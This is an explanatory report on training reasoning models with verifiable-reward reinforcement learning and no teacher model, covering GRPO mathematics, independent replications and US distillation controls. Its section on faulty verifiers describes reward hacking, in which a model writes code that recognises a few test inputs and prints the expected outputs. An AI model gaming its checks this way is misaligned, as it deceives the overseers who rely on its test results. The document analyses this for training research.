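# Rebuilding reasoning ability without a teacher model, and what it implies for distillation controls

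## What it means to train a reasoning model without a teacher

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the output of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. A company can also distill a rival's model by sending questions to the rival's commercial service and training on the answers, and this practice has become a matter of trade and security policy. Distillation controls are the technical, contractual and legal measures that American developers and the US government use to try to stop this practice.

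Reasoning models are language models that write out their working at length, in what is called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Traces from a stronger model, the teacher, are good training material for a weaker one. But a developer can instead have its own model attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce whatever led to the correct attempts. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and in principle it needs no teacher.

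Suppose a developer with competent engineers, a fair supply of chips and a decent model of its own loses all access to the outputs of frontier models. What could it still build, at what cost, and how much later? If reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and the model's own text can replace a teacher model, distillation controls mostly raise a rival's costs. Otherwise, they protect reasoning ability that a rival would struggle to rebuild.

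Direct evidence on delay is thin. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites one anonymous source, described as familiar with the matter, who said that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay of GLM-5.5, the flagship that the Chinese developer Z.AI had planned for November. The same article says the gap between major releases at Moonshot AI could grow from six months to a year or longer, but this is because of the loss of rented computing power overseas, not the loss of teacher outputs. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects anti-distillation efforts to hurt intermediate releases first, and limits on computing to hurt the large training runs behind flagships. Z.AI's releases don't fit that pattern very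 well, since its intermediate model, GLM-5.4, came out on 23 November while the flagship slipped. However, we can't infer much from a release date about how good the model would have been with a teacher.

There is even less evidence on cost. Representative Pat Harrigan, in an interview for Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), said that rivals who distil can follow the United States for 5 to 10% of the cost, but the article gives no calculation for the figure. Distillation clearly saves rivals some computing power. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, points out that a teacher generates the training data on American chips, which leaves the rival's own chips free for other work.

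A clean test of how much distillation contributes would be to train the same large model twice, with and without distilled data. According to CNAS, no outside analyst has done this because outsiders lack access to the base model, the developer's private data and the distilled data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and said that the size of its contribution is unclear from public information.

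### The stages of training, and where a teacher comes in

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from trillions of words of text, much of it from the public web. At this stage, the developer can prompt a teacher model for synthetic articles or problem sets to add to the corpus, or use it to filter out junk and duplicates. Some of the teacher's text also gets in unintentionally, because people post chatbot answers on web pages that the developer collects.

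Mid-training is a later stretch of pretraining that leans towards mathematics, science and code. CNAS's account of the pipeline omits this stage, which matters because it is a convenient point to add a teacher's worked solutions. A developer can add billions of tokens of them and still call the result a base model, the usual name for a model not yet trained to answer questions or reason at length. A claim that reinforcement learning started "from a base model" therefore doesn't show whether that model had already been trained on a teacher's solutions.

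After this comes post-training, which has two main parts. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses, which for a reasoning model are reasoning traces. Engineers call a first round of this before reinforcement learning a cold start. CNAS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the whole fine-tuning set for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, contained 6.4 billion tokens. That is a thousandth or less of a typical pretraining corpus, so a fairly small stock of teacher traces can supply all the data for this stage.

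In reinforcement learning, the student model writes its own attempts at a task, known as rollouts, and a verifier (a program or another model) decides which succeeded. The student doesn't imitate outside text, but a teacher can still set the problems, solve them to supply an answer key, remove those that are too easy, or act as the verifier. How much it matters to have a teacher as verifier depends on the task. According to CNAS, any verifier can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether someone has translated an entire codebase into another programming language and kept every feature working.

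Each training stage also affects what the next can achieve. A model that has learned from good traces solves more of the reinforcement-learning problems, including harder ones, so it has more successful attempts to learn from. The developer can then use the improved model's writing to pretrain the next model. CNAS treats this loop as the reason distillation is so effective. The loop also makes it hard to tell how much of a finished model's skill came from the teacher, since a small contribution at the cold start may have determined how much the model gained from reinforcement learning.

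### Two meanings of distillation

Toner traces the technique to a 2015 paper by the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who had image and speech recognition in mind. Their student learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as from correct answers. For a language model the idea works like this. At each point in a text the teacher gives every possible next token $v$ a probability $p(v)$, and the student gives it a probability $q(v)$. Training adjusts the student to reduce

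$$-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v),$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. If the teacher puts 70% on "therefore", 20% on "so" and 10% on "hence", the student learns all three numbers at once, including how acceptable the runners-up are.

A customer who buys answers through an interface usually sees only the token that the teacher picked. The student then trains on $-\log q(v)$ for that one token. Over many samples from the same point, the average of this loss approaches the full sum above, so purchased text provides a noisy version of the same training signal, and the buyer compensates for the noise by buying more samples. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, makes a similar distinction between authorised distillers, who may have the teacher's probabilities or inner activations, and unauthorised ones,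 who often have only its outputs.

The term is now used more broadly. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) includes training on reasoning traces, where a developer can get them, and using a frontier model as a judge or verifier during reinforcement learning. The formula doesn't directly apply to a judge's verdict, because the verdict isn't a sample of text to imitate, but it does pass the teacher's standards on to the student. Here, distillation means training a student on a teacher's answers, reasoning, token probabilities or judgments. The word implies no wrongdoing. Toner notes that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and the Frontier Model Forum counts distillation from an open model under a permissive licence as authorised. Sokhansanj reports that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models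 to some extent.

### Four grades of "without a teacher"

A teacher can contribute to training at many points, so "without a teacher" can mean several things. These meanings can be sorted into four grades, each of which keeps the conditions of the grades before it.

1. **No outside outputs in post-training.** The developer fine-tunes on no answers, solutions or traces from another developer's model, and reinforcement learning uses the student's own attempts. The base model may have read anything.
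2. **None knowingly put into pretraining either.** Nobody who assembled the pretraining or mid-training data deliberately added an outside model's text. Chatbot answers that came in with a web crawl are allowed.
3. **Machine-written text also filtered from the web data.** The developer removes such text as far as it can, or restricts itself to pages older than the chatbots and accepts a model with dated knowledge.
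4. **No outside model in any role.** None judges attempts, filters data or solves problems to produce the answer key.

Only the last fits the phrase literally. A developer who says "we did not distil" may mean only the first, and some denials are even less precise. According to VOA, Moonshot credited the gains of its Kimi K3 model to architecture and denied that they came from distillation. That denial leaves open what the training data contained.

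A project can meet the extra condition of a higher grade while failing a lower one. Suppose a university group downloads a base model that a company has released for anyone to use. The group runs reinforcement learning on 40,000 competition problems, with answers from printed solution books, and writes no example traces. But the company had included a large body of worked solutions by a frontier model in mid-training. The group can claim grade 1. It can't claim grade 2, even if it didn't know about the solutions, because the people who assembled the data did. It still satisfies the extra condition of grade 4, because it used no outside judge. If the finished model writes long traces in which it catches its own mistakes, the group's experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning taught it that habit or drew out one it had already learned from the worked solutions.

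Suppose a company pretrains its own model on books and pre-2021 web pages, pays its staff to write the example traces, and runs reinforcement learning on programming tasks. It uses a frontier model only to discard tasks with faulty instructions and to grade the design of code that has already passed its tests. The student is never trained to imitate the frontier model's text. This is grade 3, not grade 4. For the tasks with tests, the company seems to take very little from the frontier model. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, while a trace runs to thousands of tokens, and without the frontier model the company would mainly have more faulty tasks to remove itself. The company relies on the frontier model more for code design, because its verdicts are the only standard the student is trained on. Without them, the company would have to find another judge, and its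 own model may be a poor one.

A developer who loses access to frontier models tomorrow can't get new text from them for any stage of training or use one as a judge. It keeps the data it has already collected, its base models and the public web, including machine-written pages, and it may still learn from open models whose licences allow it. Experiments that start from an ordinary base model and use no outside traces or judges come closest to this situation. Strict conditions on pretraining data matter for a more scientific question, whether reinforcement learning can produce reasoning that no teacher had already written into the data. An experiment may answer only that question, or only the practical one of whether the developer could rebuild reasoning ability with what it has left.

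### The controls in December 2026

The companies apply three of the controls. Their terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, their staff watch for accounts that appear to be collecting training data and close them, and their products typically hide the full reasoning trace from the user. The other two controls are a White House memorandum, NSTM-4, dated 23 April 2026, and a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would direct the government to identify and punish what the bill calls model extraction attacks.

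Companies are using these measures, though their legal force is uneven. VOA reports that Anthropic said in September it had disrupted several distillation efforts, and that OpenAI said it had disrupted one aimed at its models' protected reasoning. Sokhansanj argues that breaching a provider's terms does not by itself generally violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, since the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021. Using false identities, or trying to regain access after a provider has cut it off, might. He also doubts that trade-secret law covers ordinary outputs, which any account holder can see. Toner warned in April that tighter monitoring is likely to flag legitimate customers too, so strict providers lose business.

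According to CNAS, the memorandum found "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities and previewed steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold the distillers accountable. The memorandum states policy and does not make distillation a crime. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also issued a public warning, Kelley reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

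The bill appears to have stalled. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April, and on 15 November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. The obvious way to pass it now is as part of the year-end defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, names three measures that congressional leaders had cleared for inclusion in that bill by early December, all of them about chips and chipmaking equipment. That doesn't prove that negotiators left distillation out, but time is short because bills that haven't passed will lapse in January, when the Democratic majorities that Lau, Frame and colleagues describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) take over.

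The AI Cyber Defense Act, a milder proposal dated 22 October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation attacks. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the bill went to the House science committee and sets no deadline for the standards. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack, and Johnson notes that the definition must leave room for ordinary sharing among open models. NIST would also have to decide whether the definition covers a company that uses a frontier model only to grade its student model's code.

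## How reinforcement learning works when only the result is checked

A developer does not need a frontier model as a grader when a simple program can check whether an attempt succeeded. The standard case is a mathematics problem with a known final answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the model's answer matches the reference answer, ignoring formatting differences, and 0 otherwise. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the model of that name, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a rule-based program could find it. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases.

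A task is verifiable in this sense if someone can write down the answer or the tests in advance, and if checking an attempt takes much less work than solving the problem. Asking how many solutions an equation has meets this standard, but asking for a proof that no other solutions exist does so only if the model writes the proof in a formal language that a computer can check. Because the program checks only the result, nobody has to supply example reasoning, but somebody still has to supply the problems and the answer key.

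### Group Relative Policy Optimization

DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and it has become the workhorse of this kind of training. The older method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to predict how well an attempt will turn out, and rewards attempts that beat the prediction. GRPO drops the second model and compares attempts at the same problem with one another. One round goes like this:

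1. The current model writes a group of $G$ rollouts for one problem.
2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, here 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. The program adjusts the model so that every token in a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more probable in its context, and every token in a rollout with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to the advantage.

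The program limits the change in two ways. It stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once that change passes a set ratio, and it penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all eight attempts are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

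Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived an exact formula for the update from a group of attempts. With $k$ correct attempts out of $G$, the update points from the average wrong attempt towards the average correct one, and its size is scaled by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. This standard deviation is 0.43 for two correct out of eight, 0.5 for an even split, and zero when the attempts are all correct or all wrong. They applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong, so the sampling for those groups would be wasted.

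*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much weight problems of different difficulty get, and a further division by the length of the rollout. The second division gives a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets, so some of the growth in length during training may come from the formula and not from better reasoning. How much this affects accuracy is unclear. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), removing both divisions when training a model with a billion parameters raised accuracy by between 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points after 80 steps, about as much as two runs of the same method differ.

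A cruder feature of GRPO is that all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage. If the model blunders, notices and recovers, training reinforces the blunder too. This washes out over many rollouts, provided that good steps tend to lead to good results. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, made the condition precise for a simplified model that chooses one of its existing skills at each step. Training makes a choice more likely if

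$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the model makes this choice})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{it makes another})}>1.$$

If rollouts that begin by drawing a diagram succeed 30% of the time and the others succeed 10% of the time, the ratio of success rates is 3, and the model learns to draw diagrams without being told to.

### When no attempt succeeds

If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success is $1-(1-p)^G$. The first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average.

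| Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts to first success | At least one success in 16 | At least one success in 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 15% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.6% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.16% | 1.3% |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of its model, by reinforcement learning alone. It sampled 16 attempts per question and went through its questions about 1.6 times, for a total of roughly 26 attempts at each question. If the model's success rate on a problem began at 0.1% and stayed there, it would have had about a 2.5% chance of ever producing a correct attempt to learn from.

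The obvious remedy is a larger group, but that takes a lot of computing power. For a 95% chance of at least one success at $p=0.001$, the developer needs about 3,000 attempts, each of which may run to thousands of tokens. Using groups that large for every problem would also be wasteful. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem the model solves half the time yields 95% of its full training signal with 11 attempts, whereas one it solves 5% of the time needs 69. A developer can therefore save computing power by matching the number of attempts to the problem's difficulty.

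Training on easier problems is another remedy, and it takes fewer resources. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small model a list of connections in a star-shaped network and asked it for the path from the centre to a named endpoint. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never succeeded, and none of the four training methods they tried changed that, although three were designed for sparse rewards. Two of those three score a partial attempt by completing it several times and counting the successes, which doesn't help if every completion fails.

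The two researchers then filled half of the training set with networks of five branches with five nodes each, and the model also learned the hard task, with no change to the algorithm. A model trained only on these five-by-five networks solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones. But not every easy problem helped. Networks with only two branches taught the model to stop after trying two, and networks with very short branches taught it to look the answer up in the list. Easier problems seem to help only if they require the same skill as the hard ones.

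A third remedy separates sampling from training. The developer samples many attempts, discards those that fail the check, fine-tunes the model on the rest, and repeats with the improved model. This is rejection sampling with self-fine-tuning. It is a form of expert iteration, the general name for loops in which a slow search finds good solutions and the model then learns to produce them directly. The best-known version for language models is STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues proposed in 2022. STaR adds a step called rationalisation for problems the model can't solve. The developer gives the model the correct answer as a hint, asks for reasoning that leads to it, and trains the model on that reasoning without the hint.

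Salas (2026) gives a small example in *Governance Records as Supervision*. He had the open model Qwen3-14B solve block-stacking puzzles in its slow mode, which writes a reasoning trace, and kept 24 plans that a standard plan-checking program accepted. He then trained the same model on those plans to answer in its fast mode, without a trace. On 80 new puzzles, the fast mode went from 1 correct plan to 57, and eight repeat runs with different random seeds gave between 45 and 70. The untrained model's slow mode solved 30 of the 80, so the model already had much of the ability, and training let it use that ability reliably without a trace. It is unclear how much the checker contributed to the gain. In the first comparison, training on plans the checker had selected gave 102 correct answers out of 160, against 69 for plans the model had picked for itself, but this advantage did not hold up over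 eight further seeds.

Human solutions can also get a model started. If a solution takes ten steps and the model has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If the developer supplies the first five steps from a textbook, the model finishes about once in 32 attempts, and the developer can supply fewer steps as the model improves. Complete solutions are harder to use because people leave out steps when they write for other people. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, note that training directly on these solutions makes a reasoning model worse. They gave the human solution to a frozen copy of the model, had the copy write out the full reasoning in its own style, and trained the model on the result. They also penalised the model for jumping to a known result without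 deriving it, a common fault when a model can see the answer as it writes.

The smaller of their two datasets tested a pure zero-reward case, using 417 competition problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in 32 attempts each. Training on those problems with GRPO reduced the share of benchmark problems that the model could solve in repeated attempts. Across the experiments, their own method used fewer than 1,000 human solutions and no outside model for the rewriting, and it raised the share solved in 128 attempts by up to 31%. They note that expert solutions could cost $1,000 or more each, so a set of 1,000 might cost a million dollars or more, which a serious developer could probably still afford.

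### Can training go beyond what the base model samples?

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning of this kind can only sharpen a model. The argument runs as follows.

1. The model trains on nothing but its own attempts.
2. A group of attempts with no success in it produces no update.
3. If a solution is rare enough, no affordable number of attempts will contain it.
4. So training can reinforce only solutions that the base model already produces at some reasonable rate.

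If this is right, no amount of reinforcement learning can fully replace a teacher, because the teacher's traces can contain solutions that the student would never have sampled. Experiments have tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after training, and the results are mixed.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a version of the limit. If the base model gives the correct response with probability $\alpha$, the number of checks that training needs grows roughly with $1/\alpha$, which is manageable unless $\alpha$ is tiny. But if the base model does little better than choosing tokens at random, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. With two options per token and 50 tokens, a random guess is right once in $2^{50}$ tries, about a thousand trillion. If a verifier checks the work after every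 token, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the length. The theorem covers the worst case and assumes that only the model's last layer learns and that each problem has exactly one acceptable response. For a real mathematics problem, a verifier that checks only the result accepts any derivation that reaches the right number.

The weak point in the argument is the move from the current model to the base model. Every update changes the model that writes the next attempts, so a solution that was out of reach at the start may come within reach later. In the ten-step problem, the model started with a success rate of 50% per step and 0.1% overall. If practice on shorter problems raises each step to 80%, the overall rate becomes $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, and an ordinary group of 16 attempts will usually contain a success. At 90% per step, the overall rate is 35%. The model might fail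 every attempt at the long problem early in training and still learn to solve it without ever having to find a one-in-a-million solution.

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved that a simplified transformer can learn to carry out a chain of operations when it is rewarded only for the final state. Trained on long chains alone, it gets stuck because the initial training signal is exponentially small. If the training mixture includes shorter chains, and each length is only a modest multiple of the one before, the model masters the short chains first, which makes slightly longer ones solvable, and it reaches the longest in a reasonable time. If the gaps between lengths are large, its performance stays flat for long periods and then jumps. They also showed that supervised fine-tuning on worked steps gets the model past the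 length at which outcome rewards alone fail. This suggests that a teacher's traces would give similar help to a developer whose problem set has gaps.

Even this result depends heavily on the base model. Huang, Wen and colleagues build a transformer that already performs each single operation perfectly, so it only has to learn to combine them. Barzilai and colleagues also start with the skills in place, and show that training can still settle on the wrong combination if the base model is poor. Suppose a model sets up an integral correctly but nearly always gets the integration wrong, while a rough estimate gives the right answer 5% of the time. Setting up the integral then lowers its chance of success, so the model will learn to estimate instead. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise reports experiments in which reinforcement learning built new combinations when fine-tuning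 had first taught the component skills, but otherwise mostly amplified what the model could already do.

The theorems on the two sides are compatible, but they make different assumptions about whether a path of intermediate problems connects what the model can already do to what the developer wants. School and competition mathematics offers decades of problems at every level of difficulty, so a path probably exists there. A path is less likely for work with few checkable tasks of intermediate difficulty. In either case, the model has to get the component knowledge from somewhere else, usually pretraining.

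Training can also lose solutions that the base model had. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Plain policy-gradient training, the basis of GRPO, reduces the probability of that response to nearly zero while the average reward goes up, and recovery then takes exponentially many steps. With a single problem, this requires partial scores, which let a mediocre response displace the best one. It can't happen with a right-or-wrong reward, because the average reward is then the chance of a correct answer, although something similar seems possible when many problems compete for the same parameters. Penalising departures from the original base model doesn't prevent the loss, but it helps to penalise departures from a reference copy that is regularly replaced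 with the latest version of the model. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps when it trained R1-Zero.

### What a faulty verifier teaches

A verifier can reject correct answers. If its rule doesn't count 1/2 as equal to 0.5, a correct attempt that gives 1/2 gets the same negative advantage as a wrong one, and the model learns to write decimals, which does little harm. An error in the answer key is worse, because only attempts that give the same wrong answer earn a reward.

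It can also accept bad work. Suppose it wrongly rejects a share $a$ of correct attempts and wrongly accepts a share $b$ of incorrect ones, at random. The average reward is then

$$b+(1-a-b)\,p,$$

which still rises with the true success rate $p$ as long as $a+b<1$. Random errors therefore weaken the signal without reversing it. But they are a serious nuisance on hard problems. If $p$ is 0.1% and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong attempts, about ten in every eleven accepted attempts are wrong, and a developer who uses rejection sampling would be fine-tuning mostly on errors. Lucky guesses have the same effect even when the verifier works perfectly. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common source of training problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about once in 1,000 tries.

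Systematic errors are more dangerous because the model can learn to exploit them, which is known as reward hacking. If a programming task has only three test cases, code that recognises those three inputs and prints the expected outputs will pass. GRPO makes this worse because it gives rare successes a large advantage. If one rollout out of 16 passes with such a trick and the other 15 attempt the task properly but fail, the trick gets an advantage of +3.87, so it can spread quickly. More tests help, but a verifier can only enforce the rules it was given. Salas notes that his plan checker establishes that a plan satisfies the stated rules, but not that the rules are complete.

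The alternative to a fixed rule is a trained model that scores attempts. It can judge work that no rule covers, but *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) warns that its scores, like hand-designed ones, tend to be open to reward hacking. DeepSeek did not use scoring models for reasoning tasks because of this risk and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power. It did use them for general requests in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

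## What independent replications reproduced

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on its own base model, so its results alone couldn't show whether the method would work for anyone else. Other groups could test that because Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and others let anyone download their base models. Several groups had tested it within about two months of R1's release in January 2025. Their scores are outdated as a measure of what AI can do, but they are still good evidence on whether the method works outside DeepSeek.

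The usual test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Its two papers have 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

### Four runs on the same base model

DeepSeek and three other groups ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek's version scored 47% on AIME 2024.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached 48.1%, using PPO instead of GRPO and rewarding only a correct final answer. The model trained for 1,100 steps on 129,000 problems, mostly in mathematics, then for another 100 steps on about 13,000 of them that it had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts. At 8,192 attempts per step, the whole run took nearly ten million.

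*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025) reached 50% with 17,000 competition problems and a modified version of GRPO. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2025) used the simplest recipe, with about 8,000 problems from a standard training set, and reached 27%. Before training, the base model scored 4.5% in the *SimpleRL-Zoo* tests and close to zero in the *DAPO* tests.

Both Hu's group and Yu's claim to beat DeepSeek, but each lead amounts to less than one exam problem, so it's safer to call the three results a tie. Hu's group also reports needing a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, and Yu's reports needing half as many. Steps differ in size between projects, and neither group gives its total GPU hours, so these fractions are weak evidence of savings in compute.

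The base model's training data may include the 2024 problems, since Alibaba released the model in September 2024. It can't include the 2025 exam, which took place the following February, and Hu and colleagues' model scored 36% on that exam. Memorisation could explain part of the gain, but probably not most of it.

Yu and colleagues needed more than the published recipe to get to 50%. Their first run, with ordinary GRPO, reached only 30%, and they note that other groups had similar trouble. They then made changes one after another:

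| Change, added to the ones above it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore attempts that hit the length limit, instead of marking them wrong | 36% |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| Penalise overlong attempts gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight, however long the attempt | 42% |
| Replace problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail | 50% |

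The second change addresses a problem with the usual limit on updates. A token with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% before the training program stops rewarding the increase, while a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%, so the model soon produces little beyond the tokens it already favored. The last change deals with groups of answers that all receive the same reward, to which GRPO assigns zero advantage. It brought the largest gain, though the size of each gain depends on the order in which the researchers made the changes.

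Those 20 points came from know-how that a developer in early 2025 had to discover. Yu and colleagues released their code and data, so a developer who loses access to a teacher model today can start from their improved version.

The Allen Institute for AI adopted a similar fix for its own open models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), its training program keeps drawing new problems until it has filled the batch with ones the model solves on some attempts but not others. This made training much more stable in the RL-Zero runs, which started from the base model. The institute also published the base model's training data, so outsiders can search it for a teacher's text, which they can't do with Qwen.

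The flagship reasoning models in the same report, Olmo 3 Think, are not teacher-free, because they learned to prefer answers by a large Qwen3 model over answers by a small one. In work on those models, better scheduling of the chips cut the compute needed for one pass through the reinforcement-learning data from 14 days on nine machines to seven days on five.

TinyZero, a project from Berkeley, trained a Qwen base model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its developers put the cost at under $30. The model learned to try combinations and check them. This is a narrow skill, and a program can generate endless Countdown puzzles of any difficulty, so the result is weak evidence about harder tasks.

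### Where each project started

Many of the best-known open reasoning projects of 2025 didn't begin with a base model. DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1 ran reinforcement learning on small models that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces. INTELLECT-2 began with QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model from Alibaba. Open-R1, which Hugging Face set up to reproduce R1 in the open, became best known for a dataset of R1's traces and for models fine-tuned on them. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did start from a base model, one with a trillion parameters.

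| Starting point | Projects | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Open-Reasoner-Zero, SimpleRL-Zoo, DAPO, TinyZero, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, Ring-Zero | Reinforcement learning can produce a reasoning model with no teacher's traces in post-training |
| Model fine-tuned on R1's traces | DeepScaleR, Skywork-OR1 | Reinforcement learning can improve a student that a teacher has already taught to reason |
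| Another developer's finished reasoning model | INTELLECT-2 | Outsiders can continue the training of a model that already reasons well |
| Base or chat model, then R1's traces | Open-R1 | A student can learn to reason from a teacher's traces |

Only the projects in the top row are direct evidence of what a developer could do without a teacher. The starting point makes a large difference for small models. Hu and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model and reached 3.5% on AIME 2024. DeepScaleR, a model of the same size, surpasses OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, according to the title of its announcement. The projects used different data and different versions of Qwen, but much of the gap probably comes from R1's traces. DeepScaleR used both distillation and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can replace distillation.

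Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning doesn't always help, though. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B, a base model from the French company Mistral, on a popular set of general chat examples and then applied the usual reinforcement learning. The final average on six mathematics tests was 49.6% with no fine-tuning, 44.6% after 20 steps of it, and 34.0% after 4,000 steps. Fine-tuning on short mathematical solutions also lowered the best performance the model could reach. The advantage of the distilled starting points seems to come from long traces in particular, and imitating ordinary answers seems to make a model explore less.

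As far as their reports show, all six projects in the top row meet the conditions for grade 1 (no outside outputs in post-training). Hu and colleagues used another language model to estimate how hard each problem was, and Yu and colleagues used one to reword problems so that every answer was a whole number, but a developer could do both jobs with its own model. Whether any of the six meets grade 2 depends on the base model's training data. Zeng and colleagues say that Alibaba used extensive synthetic data to pretrain Qwen2.5, which could have come from Alibaba's own models or from someone else's.

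### Why results differed between model families

Most early replications used Qwen, which raised the suspicion that the method worked only because of something peculiar to Qwen. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained ten base models with nearly the same settings. These are the results for six of them:

| Base model | Average on six mathematics tests, before and after | AIME 2024, before and after |
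|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | 0.5 → 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | 4.5 → 27.2 |

Every model's average score improved. Llama's doubled, but more than half of its gain came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the model made no progress on the AIME math exam. Qwen2.5-7B, a slightly smaller model, went from almost nothing to 15.6% on AIME. However, Mistral-Small-24B gained more on average than the largest Qwen model, so the method also works on models outside the Qwen family.

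The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers had to give the weaker models easier problems. When they trained Mistral-7B on the harder set, it rarely found a correct answer, and its responses grew longer without getting more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B, however, did worse when trained on the easy set than on the hard one. A strict answer-format rule also hurt Llama, which couldn't follow it at first and so lost the reward for correct work.

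Qwen seems to have started with behaviors that the other models had to acquire. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to look for signs of checking and backtracking in the responses. With training, the share of Mistral-Small-24B's responses that showed these signs rose from almost zero to about half. The 7B and 32B Qwen models showed them before training and changed little. Some of Qwen's gains may also reflect test problems in its pretraining data.

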